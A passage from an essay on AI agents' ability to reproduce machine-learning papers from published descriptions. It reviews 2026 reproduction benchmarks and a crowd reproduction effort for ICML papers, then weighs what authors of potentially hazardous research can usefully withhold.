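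An attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper. The agents had an advantage over an ordinary reader because the papers' authors had supplied written clarifications of anything unclear.

### What newer agents can rebuild

These scores are now out of date, and several tests from 2026 give a better idea of what withholding code achieves. The most relevant, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. For each paper, it selected one central result, in the version that needed the least compute but still supported the paper's claim. An agent succeeded if it reproduced that result, within a set tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself.

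| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 33 | 15% |

This is evidence that agents have not made withholding code pointless. Missing code was also a bigger obstacle than missing weights, at least for experiments this small. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each experiment at 96 hours on a high-end graphics card, or $192 at their price of $2 an hour, so they excluded any model that was expensive to train.

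Still, the success rates probably understate what a determined person could do. The four agents did not include any of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the commonest mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A person supervising the agent could correct both problems. The agents also failed on most papers for which everything was public, so much of the difficulty had nothing to do with withholding. (The three groups contain different papers, which may differ in difficulty too.)

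Training can also make agents better at replicating papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a fairly small model, with 27 billion weights, that learned to do this by directing other coding agents. On papers it had not trained on, it did better than two much more general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Even stronger agents still rarely reproduce results in full. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, set 93 tasks from 12 areas of research, many of which involve scientific simulations. The best agent, which the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 results. Agents often built a plausible model and ran it, then failed to confirm that it was right.

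Someone misusing a paper's method doesn't need to confirm its results, as a scientist does. A fraudster can still deceive people by telephone with a cloned voice that gets 4% of words wrong instead of 2%. Tests that require a reproduction to match the paper's exact number therefore apply a scientist's standard, and a much less accurate reproduction may be enough for misuse.

A test from December 2026 comes closer to measuring that. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley took the public code of 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main idea. Agents had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers. When a team publishes nearly all its code but withholds one crucial file, outsiders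 are in much the same position as these agents, so someone may soon write a replacement.

None of these studies used papers that their authors considered dangerous. A commercial agent might refuse to rebuild a hazardous tool, and misusers would then be limited to models they can run and alter themselves.

### Thousands of papers in 19 days

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the research website alphaXiv invited the public to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with AI agents. The organisers wrote in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* that many papers come without code or make claims that are hard to reproduce. Participants earned two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one point for testing it at a smaller scale. Hugging Face also offered prizes and free computing time.

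According to a summary of Abid's report, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. Missing artifacts were one of the main reasons that other attempts were inconclusive, which again suggests that withholding them still makes papers harder to reproduce. But the effort was much larger than the 2019 NeurIPS challenge, which covered 173 papers, and authors can no longer assume that a paper is too obscure for anyone to try to reproduce.

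The verdicts warrant some caution. In a forum thread started by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, another user counted 405 claims that the judge had marked both verified and refuted. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical statement at the very end of the range it covered and found it false there, while another agent tested mostly inside the range and concluded that the statement was true. The judge had assessed each attempt on its own evidence.

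Other agents check papers without rebuilding them. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) have a language model diagram how a paper gets from its data to its results and rate how well the text describes each step. In 61% of cases, its verdicts agreed with those of people who had tried to reproduce the work. An author could use such a tool to look for missing steps, but it is too inaccurate to establish whether leaving out a particular step would stop anyone from reproducing the work.

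Agents can also look for faults in public code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using problems that users had reported in the code of 1,149 recent papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with their code. The agent found code for 87 papers, but only eight had code it could find for every result it traced. Researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged only 1.7% of them wrong. So even authors who mean to publish everything often leave something out, which can slow down people who want to misuse the work as well as scientists.

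### What is cheap to rebuild

The evidence suggests that code is generally easy to rebuild if the paper describes it fully, while weights, rare data and undisclosed steps are harder to reproduce. Both claims need some qualification.

Code is the least certain to be easy to recreate, given the 15% success rate in *RECLAIM*. Agents do much better when the description is complete and they have the original data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or results, and the agents could largely recover the published findings. People had already reproduced these papers, though, and statistical analyses are usually simpler than training a model. In a smaller study, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, agents matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce from four papers. These studies suggest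 that agents can easily recreate well-specified code, but many papers don't specify their code well.

Withholding a model's weights restricts access more when the model is expensive to train. If training costs millions of dollars, most people will not be able to obtain the model until another organisation publishes something similar. If training costs a few hundred dollars and the code and data are public, withholding the weights stops only people who want a model that is already trained.

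Outsiders can sometimes replace private data with public data. Google trained Imagen partly on internal data, but other teams trained comparable models on public images. Withholding works better for data that outsiders can't reproduce, such as laboratory measurements or a record of which proteins passed a screening test.

Undisclosed steps are the hardest to judge. Raff succeeded much more often when authors answered his questions, which suggests that such steps can matter a great deal. An agent can try hundreds of variations where he tried a few, but it needs some way to tell when it has found the right one.

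### What to hold back, and what to ask for

Authors deciding what to withhold should start with whatever a misuser would find hardest to replace. If a model was expensive to train, the weights are the hardest to replace, and the team can often publish its code, though Google and Meta withheld both. If a model is cheap to train, the training code and detailed description are nearly as sensitive as the weights, so withholding only one of the three does little to prevent misuse.

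The hypothetical image team is in this second position, because anyone with its last training script could rebuild the model in a day. If the team withholds the script, protection against misuse depends almost entirely on how vaguely the paper describes the last stage of training. Before submitting, the team could give a capable agent everything it plans to publish and ask the agent to rebuild the script. If the agent succeeds, withholding the script mostly inconveniences honest readers, and the team should consider cutting the description further or delaying the paper until a defence is ready. If the agent fails, the result holds only for that agent, so the team should repeat the test when stronger ones appear.

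If a paper's text already explains a method in full, reviewers can fairly ask what withholding the code is supposed to prevent. If the team has withheld expensive weights, reviewers can answer many of their questions by using a hosted copy, and the authors can run extra experiments on request.

NeurIPS and IJCAI both accept a detailed description in place of a private artifact. This made more sense when an expert needed weeks to turn a description into a working program. For hazardous work, a reviewer who asks for every missing setting may in effect be asking the authors to publish the code. It would be safer for the reviewer to ask to see those settings in confidence.
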